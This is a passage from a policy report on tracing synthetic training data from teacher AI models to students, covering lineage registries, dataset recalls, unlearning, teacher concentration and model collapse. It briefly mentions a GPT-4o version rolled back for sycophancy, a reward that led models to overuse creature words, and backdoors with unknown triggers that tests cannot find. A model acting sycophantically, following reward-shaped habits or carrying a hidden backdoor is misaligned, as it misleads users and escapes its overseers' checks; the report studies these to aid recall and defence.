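1. The maker of a dataset deposits a record naming the teacher and the dataset's identifier.
2. The developer of each student deposits a record listing its datasets, base model and any direct teachers.
3. When someone reports a credible fault in a teacher, the registry follows the links and contacts the developers of the students it finds.

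The laboratory that made the maths set would not learn who had trained on it, and rivals would learn nothing about anyone's data. Confidential disclosure has some precedent. Blankvoort and colleagues note that developers are expected to meet most of the AI Act's requirements through internal or confidential documents, and that the public summary is an exception.

A registry would need access controls. Hashing each teacher's name would hide very little, because there are few widely used teachers and a rival could hash every likely name and compare the results. The registry would also become a target for attackers, who could use its records to find products that might share a newly discovered weakness.

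Some developers would have reason to hide records even from a confidential registry. A company that trained on a rival's outputs in breach of the rival's terms would create evidence against itself by recording this, and a court might later order the registry to hand it over. Legal protection for deposited records could encourage such companies to take part, but would also make it harder for the rival to enforce its terms. Registries for pedigree cattle had an easier task, because breeders got their calves registered in return for naming the sire.

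Somebody would also have to check that deposits were complete. Chang and colleagues suggest using fingerprints to look for inconsistencies with what developers report. A match with a teacher model that the developer had not declared would justify questioning the developer.

### The cost of keeping records

Friedman and Leiserson support bills of materials for AI but warn against requiring them before people agree on what they should contain. Companies might put off investing, or spend heavily on collecting information that does little to reduce risk. Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a small common core of information, as happened with ordinary software, so that toolmakers know what to automate.

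Companies already bear some of this cost in other ways. OASIS argues that those without provenance records overpay for poor data and then spend heavily on cleaning it. IBM, which helped develop the Data & Trust Alliance standards, reports testing whether they could speed up its reviews of incoming data. Both organisations are promoting the standards, so their optimism deserves some caution, but a company that must review a dataset before using it has reason to want the provenance details supplied with it.

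Even a record for every item would take little storage. The 8 trillion synthetic tokens made for the Trinity models would make up 8 billion documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A 100-byte record for each, with codes that point to the full teacher, prompt and filter details, would take up 800 gigabytes. The text itself would occupy 32 terabytes at about 4 bytes per token, so the records would add 2.5%.

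The staff time is harder to estimate, but small organisations can evidently produce a public summary. The summaries Blankvoort and colleagues found included those of three small organisations that emphasise openness about data, while the largest companies had published none. A summary takes much less work than the full minimum record, though, and these developers may have kept unusually good files.

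Old data is the hardest to document because developers would have to reconstruct details that nobody saved. For models marketed before August 2025, the European Commission lets developers leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they state and justify each gap. Outputs from the teacher models of those years have had the longest time to spread into other datasets, so some of the most widely inherited text may also have the poorest records.

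## What would a recall of a defective teacher's data involve?

A recall would start with a confirmed fault in one teacher model and end with a decision about every dataset and model made from its outputs. Developers have carried out parts of this process, but there seems to be no public case of recalling a synthetic dataset because of a fault in its teacher and tracing that fault to the student models.

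| Step | What exists today | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the defect | Developers' tests, outside research, official evaluations in the EU | The teacher's developer, researchers, the AI Office |
| Fix the affected versions and dates | Release notes, and generation logs if somebody kept them | The teacher's developer, dataset makers |
| List the descendants | Partial lineage graphs, metadata on Hugging Face | Dataset makers, hosting platforms, the European Commission |
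| Notify their owners | Public notices, but no shared directory of owners | Whoever holds the list |
| Test each descendant | Tests for faults that somebody has already described | Each student's developer |
| Withdraw, retrain, patch or label | Examples of all four, but few legal duties | Each developer, and regulators in some cases |

### Confirming a fault and dating it

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that went through most of these steps inside one company. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI noticed in November 2025 but wasn't alarmed. Use of the word grew with later models, and staff eventually saw that it was concentrated in a personality setting called Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about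 78 times as many mentions as any other response.

OpenAI then compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit had also spread to responses generated without the Nerdy setting. Synthetic data was one likely route, since many of the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained the words. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without those examples, so it is unknown how much of the habit came from them and how much from the reward.

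The search also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which a recall that tested only for goblins would have missed. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of the creatures. All this took months, even though OpenAI could read its own training records. An outside developer with a dataset generated by GPT-5.1 would have had much less information to work with.

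Dates matter because a model can change while its name stays the same. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates. OpenAI rolled one back in spring 2025 because it made the model sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree). The rollback didn't affect answers that people had already saved. If a dataset's record lists only "GPT-4o", its owner can't tell whether the withdrawn version wrote any of the data.

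### Retracted datasets that stayed in use

Taking down a dataset does not remove it from circulation. The best evidence comes from MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of celebrities' faces, and DukeMTMC, video of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) looked for both afterwards in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*.

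| After the retraction | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in papers from 2020, in a 20% sample | 54 | 73 |
| Original dataset | Still on two websites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |

If the sample was representative, papers from 2020 used the two datasets about 270 and 365 times, respectively. These are minimum figures, because Peng and colleagues had no systematic way to find every derived dataset and looked mostly at published research.

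After DukeMTMC was taken down, researchers kept using its data, mostly through derived datasets. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same researchers counted at least 135 papers that used the data after the takedown. Of these, 116 used derived datasets, according to *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020). Most of those papers could therefore still have appeared even if nobody had kept a copy of the original.

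The creators also gave users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", and the DukeMTMC page stopped loading. A recall notice should describe the defect and what owners of copies should do, as the Angus association's notices to breeders did.

Use may fade with time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. The two searches used different methods, which may explain some of the drop.

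### How LAION cleaned and re-released its dataset

LAION-5B shows a better way to withdraw a dataset. It is a list of 5.8 billion links to captioned images, published by the non-profit LAION and used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. According to 404 Media, a December 2023 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION took the dataset down on 19 December and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it.

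The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, came out more than eight months later. LAION (2024) obtained 16.2 million hashes of known illegal images and web addresses from child protection organisations. It could compare these with its own images because it had calculated hashes of them in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It removed 2,236 matching links without anyone having to open them. Many of those links were probably dead already.

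LAION also gave owners of derived datasets a safe way to clean their copies, which is to delete every link that is missing from Re-LAION-5B. The missing links include tens of millions of harmless ones, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few are illegal. The maker of a synthetic dataset could publish hashes of its sound items in the same way, but reworded or reformatted items would no longer match.

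Notification went badly at the start. LAION complains that it learned of the study from the press, one day before publication, although the Stanford researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the responsible organisation first and publish once it has had time to act. With an AI backdoor, attackers could also learn from an early public warning which trigger to use. But private warnings can reach only the owners somebody has listed, so a recall would also need a public notice.

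Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion trained on LAION data stayed on Hugging Face until late August 2024, when the company Runway removed it. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, wanted the other "tainted models" withdrawn too.

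### Why deleting the data does not repair a student

Training is a long series of small changes to a model's weights. If θ₀ is the set of weights at the start and uₜ the change at step t, the finished model has the weights

θ = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T.

A trained model doesn't look anything up in its training data when it answers a question, so deleting the faulty data doesn't change its weights or its behaviour. Even a developer who had saved every weight update couldn't simply subtract the ones that came from the faulty data, because each later update depended on the weights that earlier ones had produced.

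Retraining without the faulty data is the most reliable remedy. The developer goes back to the last weights saved before the model trained on that data and repeats all later training. This may be practical for a small post-training dataset, but for pretraining data it can mean starting almost from the beginning. Retraining still fails if the same fault enters through another dataset.

### Can a model unlearn its training data?

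Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data, at far less cost than retraining. One simple method minimises

−L(forget) + λL(keep),

where L measures how badly the model predicts a set of text and λ sets how strongly to protect its other abilities. This makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text and holds it steady on the rest.

Compressing a model can bring back knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. To make a model cheaper to run, companies often store each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 different values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains how this can reverse unlearning. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. Compression rounds it back to 0.50. In some of the paper's experiments, this happened to enough weights that compression recovered more than 80% of the forgotten knowledge.

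*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Compression to 8 bits did no harm, but compression to 4 bits restored forgotten content even in models that had passed their checks at full precision. No method removed the content well, kept the model useful and withstood compression at the same time.

Other methods have done better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no evident recovery after compression to either 4 or 8 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports more mixed results for its own method. After 4-bit compression, a score for remembered knowledge rose by 9.4 points on a test based on news articles and fell by 5.4 points on one based on books. Whoever approves a repair should therefore test the model in the compressed form that people will use.

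Further training can also bring the knowledge back. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), unlearning mostly alters the dominant patterns in a model's internal activity, and a little retraining reverses those changes. The paper's method alters weaker patterns, where retraining undoes less of the change. This matters most for open models, because people who download them often train them further and could restore a fault by accident.

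Even confirming that a model has lost the information is hard. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, proposes retraining both the unlearned model and a model that never saw the data, with the same small training budget. If the unlearned model recovers the information consistently faster, it probably still held some of it. The comparison needs a model trained without the data, which unlearning is meant to make unnecessary. For a large student, a developer could probably afford the comparison only on a smaller copy.

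These experiments also concern identifiable information, such as a news article or a set of facts. A preference for owls that the student learned from lists of numbers would be harder to remove, because making the student worse at predicting the numbers might not change the preference. None of these studies tested whether it would.

### Corrective training and patches

A developer can instead train the student towards the behaviour it should have had. Anthropic did this with the early version of Claude 4 that had learned Claude 3's inventions. It gave the model prompts from the research paper behind the leaked text and trained it to answer like Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not learned from that text. Willison quotes Anthropic's statement that this "largely—but not completely" removed the behaviour. The training also made Sonnet 3.7 a teacher of the new model, so the lineage record should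 include it.

Anthropic now adds canary strings to the model transcripts it publishes. These are distinctive sequences of characters that let developers find those transcripts and leave them out of training. They help only if other developers search for them and nobody removes them.

The quickest remedy is an instruction to the model, such as the one OpenAI gave Codex. The instruction doesn't change the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove it. Anyone who runs the model without the instruction, including to generate training data, still gets the fault. The instruction can limit the harm while a developer retrains the model, but the model's descendants would remain on the recall list.

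### What regulators can order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already ordered a company to delete models because of the data used to develop them. In 2021, it alleged that Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. JOLT Digest reported that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called this an "important course correction" from earlier settlements.

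The FTC went less far in a 2026 case. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The FTC's proposed order bars OkCupid and its parent company, Match, from misrepresenting how they collect and share personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). It does not bind Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai nevertheless certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. By then those models could have been in use for up to 12 years, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from them survive.

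In both cases, the FTC acted because a company had broken its privacy promises. It would have no similar grounds to act against an honestly made dataset with a leap-year error. Neither case dealt with student models that other companies might have trained on the deleted models' outputs.

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty much closer to a product recall. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system that breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

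According to *Article 20* on a separate site that tracks the Act, this duty will not apply until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Even then, if student A were part of a recruitment product, the product's provider would have to warn its customers, but not the laboratory that made the maths set or the developer of student B.

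For general-purpose models, the European Commission has powers that correspond to several steps of a recall. *Article 91* lets it request documents from a model's provider, and *Article 92* lets it have the model evaluated, with independent experts if it wishes. *Article 93* then lets it ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. All three articles apply to model providers, so a laboratory that publishes only a dataset could fall outside them, although its data might be the only link between a faulty teacher and dozens of students.

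### An illustration: recalling one version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct

Suppose one version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often adds probabilities it should multiply. This fault is hypothetical, but Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the model did help generate Nemotron-PrismMath, an NVIDIA dataset of maths problems and solutions, and that NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super and versions of Nemotron 3 Nano on it.

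1. **Confirm.** Testers give the suspect version and its neighbours the same few thousand probability problems. Anyone can repeat this, because Alibaba has published the weights.
2. **Date.** Alibaba publishes hashes of the faulty weights. NVIDIA checks its generation logs to see whether it used them. If it has no logs, it has to assume that it did.
3. **List.** PrismMath's page names three generating models, two of them from the Qwen2.5 family and one distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Unless each item has a label, every solution is suspect. The search must also cover the faulty model's other outputs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct processed news articles for SmolTalk, for instance, which Hugging Face used to train SmolLM2.
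4. **Notify.** Alibaba warns NVIDIA and Hugging Face, and they warn the people who built on their datasets and models. A public notice is for everybody they can't identify.
5. **Test.** NVIDIA gives the same problems to Nemotron 3 Super and each affected version of Nano, and compares the results with those of similar models that never saw PrismMath. If the fault were a hidden trait, students built on a Qwen base would come first.
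6. **Correct.** NVIDIA recomputes the answers, publishes a corrected dataset with a new version number, and retrains or patches the models that fail. Models that pass get a label with the fault, the test and the date.

The third step would be the most likely to go wrong. Some of NVIDIA's published training mixtures contain empty placeholders, which a separate program fills with data from other sources. Anyone who searched such a mixture before running the program would miss any faulty items in that data. Nemotron 3 Super also learned from a reward model built on Qwen3, a later family than Qwen2.5. The fault might have carried over from Qwen2.5, so the reward model would need its own test.

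### How gaps in the record add up

This path has only two links, from Qwen to PrismMath and from PrismMath to Nemotron. The longest chain that ModSleuth found has eight. Suppose, again as an illustration, that somebody has recorded each link with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that the record covers a whole chain of n links is 0.8ⁿ, so for eight links it is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17.

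| Chance that each link is on record | Two links | Four links | Eight links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

To trace nine in ten eight-link chains, developers would have to record almost 99% of links.

Gaps in the records are unlikely to be independent, because a developer who documents one link carefully will often document the next. If all the links in a chain were either recorded or missing together, the whole chain would be traceable 80% of the time. Several routes to the same student make it easier to identify the student but harder to trace all the faulty data. If gaps are independent, the chance of finding at least one of two separate eight-link routes is about 31%, and one is enough to put the student on the list for testing. The chance of finding both is under 3%, and a developer needs both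 to retrain without the faulty data.

### When to test descendants and when to destroy them

Destroying every descendant would be simpler than testing them, but it would remove many sound models. The choice depends on a few quantities. Let R be the cost of replacing a model, T the cost of testing it, p the chance that it has the fault, m the chance that the test misses the fault, and H the harm from leaving a faulty model in use. Destroying the model costs R. Testing it first, and replacing it only if it fails, costs on average

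T + p(1 − m)R + pmH,

if the test raises no false alarms. Suppose a model costs 100 units to replace and 2 to test, has a 10% chance of being faulty, and the test misses one fault in five. Testing first then costs 10 + 0.02H, which is less than 100 unless the harm exceeds 4,500 units, or 45 times the cost of a new model.

Most faults described in this report, such as arithmetic errors, leaked benchmark questions and a preference for goblins, are far below that level. Testing and labelling is the better policy for these, as it was for carriers of curly calf syndrome.

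Testers, however, would have little chance of finding a backdoor with an unknown trigger, so m would be close to 1, and H could be enormous in a model that controls something dangerous. It would then make sense to withdraw every descendant until someone found the trigger, and to replace them all if nobody did. Withdrawal is also reasonable when a descendant is so cheap to replace that testing it isn't worthwhile.

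Deletion can also be justified when a model behaves well. Everalbum's offence was the way it had used people's photos, however accurate its models were. If the company had kept the models, it would have kept most of what it gained by misleading its users. Images of child abuse have to be deleted because possessing them is a crime, whatever their effect on a model.

Where the law allows, a developer should keep one sealed copy of a withdrawn teacher, like Chief's stored semen, in case a student is discovered years later. If the model's weights are public, the developer should also publish the test for the fault with the withdrawal notice, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them and may have trained students of their own.

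## How concentrated is the supply of teacher models, and when is that dangerous?

In the most detailed public records, a few models account for much of the teaching. Alibaba's Qwen family has 552 direct training links in the graph that Adhikesaven and colleagues built, one more than the next three families combined. Relying on a few teachers has benefits, but it is most dangerous when a defect escapes every test or when many students failing at once would be disastrous.

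### How often developers use each teacher

Adhikesaven and colleagues counted how often each model generated, filtered, rewrote or judged data. These five came top:

| Model | Uses |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 |

They also grouped models into families and counted the training links that run directly from each family to another model or dataset.

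| Family | Direct training links | Share of these links | Models and datasets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 552 | 50.0% | 167 |
| Llama | 264 | 23.9% | 157 |
| DeepSeek | 162 | 14.7% | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 125 | 11.3% | 65 |

The effective number of sources summarises such a table in one figure. If pᵢ is the share of source i,

N = 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ².

Four equally used families would give N = 4, and a single family with all the links would give N = 1. For these four families,

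N = 1 ÷ (0.500² + 0.239² + 0.147² + 0.113²) ≈ 2.9.

The sum of squares, about 0.34, is the chance that two links picked at random lead back to the same family.

The four families are more even when measured by the number of models and datasets each one reaches, with an effective number of about 3.5. Qwen reaches only ten more models and datasets than Llama but averages 3.3 links to each, compared with Llama's 1.7. Developers who use Qwen evidently tend to use several of its models, or one model at several stages.

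Neither figure describes the whole industry. The four releases behind the graph all came from developers who publish their work openly, and who therefore have reason to choose teachers that they can download and whose licences allow training on the output. A closed company can use its own unreleased models without disclosing it. The calculation also leaves out every other family, which makes the supply look more concentrated than it is. It ignores training between families, which makes the supply look less concentrated. Each link counts once, whether it carried a thousand examples or a trillion tokens.

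### One defect reaching many students

A fault common to all Qwen models could reach 167 models and datasets in a single step. A fault in one version would reach fewer. Avoiding one teacher can mean relying more on another. Ai2, for instance, used Qwen models for all three datasets it rebuilt to keep Llama out of Olmo 3.

The same teacher can also influence a student twice. For Olmo 3, Qwen3-32B generated some of the examples of better and worse answers used in training and judged answers during reinforcement learning. If it was biased toward confident answers, it could supply examples of them and then reward the student for imitating them. A second model in either role might have exposed the bias.

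Hidden traits pass most readily when teacher and student share a base model, so the risk is greater if popular teachers are also popular bases. If developers chose base models in the same proportions as teachers, and made the two choices independently, a student's base would come from its teacher's family about 34% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because a developer who likes Qwen may use it for both. But two Qwen models can have different bases, so not every match within a family would carry the same risk.

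These counts measure exposure. Nobody has followed one known fault from a popular teacher through all its descendants to see how many acquired it.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one model to check another, or accept an answer when several models agree. Both practices work poorly if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set of questions, the rate among 349 models was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

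Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers was better. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
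|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, but all three misjudged the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The errors of the large and small models had a correlation of only 0.07, so combining them adds a lot of independent information. However, combining them did not produce the most accurate vote, because the small models were wrong much more often.

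Models also make similar errors in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were worth about 1.65 independent estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

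Agreement between models is much better evidence of a correct answer in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems, but were marked unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. In two of those six, the models were right but had written the answer in an unexpected form. The other four errors came from shared assumptions, such as using the same convention for a chemistry calculation.

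Shared teachers might explain part of this, but none of these studies compares students known to share a teacher with otherwise similar students that don't. Models also learn from much of the same web text, and some questions have a wrong answer that almost everyone finds plausible. Hossain and colleagues tested another possible cause by training three small models with a form of reinforcement learning on human preferences. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

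Models also give similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that different models' answers to open-ended requests were 71% to 82% similar on a numerical measure of meaning. They suggest shared data sources or synthetic data as possible reasons.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same request will always look alike on this measure. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for high similarity. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody can tell how unusual it is without a comparison group of people answering the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues do accept that the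 answers are concentrated. When they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river.

### Losing variety over repeated rounds of training

Model collapse is a decline in quality or variety when models train repeatedly on text that earlier models generated. It can happen even if no teacher has a fault. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that reproduces this rate generates 500 documents. The chance that none mentions the fact is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the next model trains on only those documents, neither it nor any model after it can learn the fact.

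Common material also becomes more uniform. The usual estimate of variance from 100 samples is 1% too low on average. If each model is trained only on 100 samples of its predecessor's output, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37% of the original (0.99¹⁰⁰).

The best-known demonstration of model collapse came from Shumailov and colleagues in 2024. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises collapse as a gradual loss of diversity and of a distribution's tails, meaning its rare cases. But the most alarming versions depend on how the training data changes from round to round. *Position* (2025) points out that many prominent studies deleted all earlier data after each round, which developers have no reason to do.

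Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on children's stories, then trained new models on their output over several rounds. Errors rose when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to that data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so earlier data can be worth keeping even if a model wrote it.

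Their mathematical analysis of a simple linear model explains why. If new data replaces old, each round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds add ten times as much as one. If data accumulates, later rounds are diluted by everything before them, and the total is at most proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … < 1.65,

however many rounds follow. Image models did less well. With accumulated data, a model that generated faces declined much more slowly, but it still seemed to lose details such as glasses.

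Fresh human data helps further. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a model that estimates a bell-shaped distribution from all the data so far, without knowing which samples are real. They proved that its estimates converge on the truth if any fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. Convergence is slow, though, if more than half of each batch is generated. Their update rule implies that, after t rounds with a generated share α above one half, the squared error of the estimated average shrinks roughly as

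t^(−2(1 − α)).

When 90% of the data is generated (α = 0.9), the error shrinks as t^(−0.2), so halving it takes about 32 times as many rounds. When less than half is generated, halving the error takes about twice as many. Language models are far more complicated, so this result doesn't show that one half is a safe limit for them.

Some researchers still expect model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. *Position* found eight definitions of model collapse in use, so researchers who expect it do not always mean the same thing.

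Which models learn from which also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) proves for several kinds of statistical model that error stays bounded if every model receives information, directly or through others, from a reliable source. In one of its examples, a model that trains only on its own output collapses, and so does a second model that learns from both the first model and a stable source. A developer with good data could therefore still be at risk from one bad teacher, and would need a lineage graph to notice the risk.

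### The case for relying on a few good teachers

A better teacher can improve every student that uses it, so developers would lose that benefit if they deliberately chose worse teachers for variety. Cattle breeders gained far more from Chief's milk genes than they lost to his lethal mutation. There was a similar trade-off among the judges, where the three strongest models together were more accurate than a larger, more independent group.

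A few teachers are also easier to inspect thoroughly than many. Suppose that 100 students depend on either one teacher or ten, and that each teacher independently has a 10% chance of a serious defect. Suppose also that spending the whole inspection budget on one teacher finds 90% of defects. If the budget is split equally among ten teachers, and the checks are independent, each inspection misses 0.1^0.1, or 79%, of defects.

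| | One teacher | Ten teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Students affected on average | 1 | 7.9 |
| Chance that at least one student is affected | 1% | 56% |
| Chance that all 100 are affected | 1% | Almost zero |

In this invented case, concentration is better on average. Spreading the risk is worth it only if a failure of all 100 students is more than about eight times as bad as 100 separate failures. That could be true if the students run services that are meant to back each other up, but it is unlikely if the defect is a habit of writing about goblins.

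The argument for concentration holds only if inspection can find the defects. If no test can find a defect, an average of ten of the 100 students are affected whether or not they share a teacher, but sharing one brings a 10% chance that all 100 are affected. Hidden traits and backdoors with unknown triggers are close to undetectable. Breeders had inspected Chief's descendants closely for milk production, but this did not reveal the dead embryos.

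Heavy use can make a defect easier to discover because more descendants provide more evidence, as they did for curly calf syndrome. But this depends on ancestry records and happens only after the harm has begun. Access also matters. Anyone can download and test the weights of four of the five most-used teachers in the table, but outsiders can only query GPT-4.1.

### Limits on one source's share

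Limiting how many offspring a bull may have is a direct way to contain defects that nobody has found. Suppose a bull carries a recessive variant that no other animal has, and he sires a share s of all calves. Half of his calves carry it, so it makes up s/4 of all copies of the gene. If the calves later mate at random, the share of affected animals in the next generation is

(s/4)² = s²/16.

At s = 20%, this is one in 400. At 10%, it is one in 1,600, so halving the bull's use prevents three-quarters of the cases. Inbreeding in general also depends on the effective number of sires, calculated as for teachers. With N effective sires, it rises by at least 1/(8N) each generation, which is 4.3% for 2.9 sires and 0.25% for 50.

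Limiting the number of students trained on one teacher would usually achieve less than a similar limit in cattle breeding. A student can copy a visible fault from a single teacher, so halving the number of students halves the number exposed. If a hidden trait passes only to students whose base model matches the teacher's, the benefit could be closer to that in cattle, provided developers limited their use of the same model family both as teacher and as base.

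If Qwen were capped at 35% of the links in the table and the other three families shared the rest in their present proportions, the effective number of families would rise from 2.9 to 3.6. Individual developers could apply such a cap to their own data if they knew which models had written it, but nobody could enforce one across the industry. Even the horse registry, which could enforce its rules by refusing to register foals, rescinded its mild limit on the use of stored semen.

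A small share can still be a lot of data. One per cent of a trillion tokens is ten million examples of 1,000 tokens each, which is 40 times as many as Feng needed to pass on a preference for an animal. Researchers have not established what share would be safe.

### Choosing several teachers

Using several teachers protects a student only if their faults differ. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a model from Google's Gemma family and a larger Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Models named after different companies can also be related. For instance, the DeepSeek model that helped generate PrismMath is a Qwen model further trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

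*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers a way to choose teachers. Tieman and Markou compressed answers from two models separately and then together. The combined file is smaller when the models build text from similar patterns. Across 38 models, a score for shared failures beyond chance fell from 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. When the pairs were grouped by similarity of meaning instead, the score barely differed between groups. The link between similar patterns and shared failures is modest and may not be causal, but a developer could measure the similarity from ordinary outputs before choosing teachers.

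The best number of teachers may depend on how long training on generated text continues. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. The single model did best over the first few rounds because it was trained on all the data, but four models did best over all ten. The group of 16 started poorly but improved. Diversity also helped when a tenth of each round's data was original text. The largest models had about 350 million parameters, so the best number for commercial models could be quite different.

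### Sampling from original sources

Developers can also reduce hidden repetition by sampling from the datasets that others descend from, which Li and colleagues call provenance-based sampling. They selected datasets with no recorded source in their lineage graph, favouring those that many others had borrowed from. After they removed near-duplicate questions, 570,000 remained.

They measured variety with the Vendi score, which works like an effective number of completely different items. A set of identical questions scores 1.

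| Dataset | Size | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance-based sample | 570,000 | 452 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 615,000 | 438 |
| MegaScience | 1.2 million | 374 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 133 |

The sample had less than half as many items as OpenThoughts3 but scored more than three times as high, so size is a poor guide to variety. It scored only about 3% higher than OpenHermes-2.5, an ordinary mixture of existing datasets.

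The score measures diversity and doesn't show whether the data is safe. Li and colleagues' graph includes datasets but not models, so a dataset with no recorded source may still have been generated by a single model. They also scored only the questions, though many of a teacher's faults would appear in the answers. If one faulty teacher answered all 570,000 questions, the score would still be 452.
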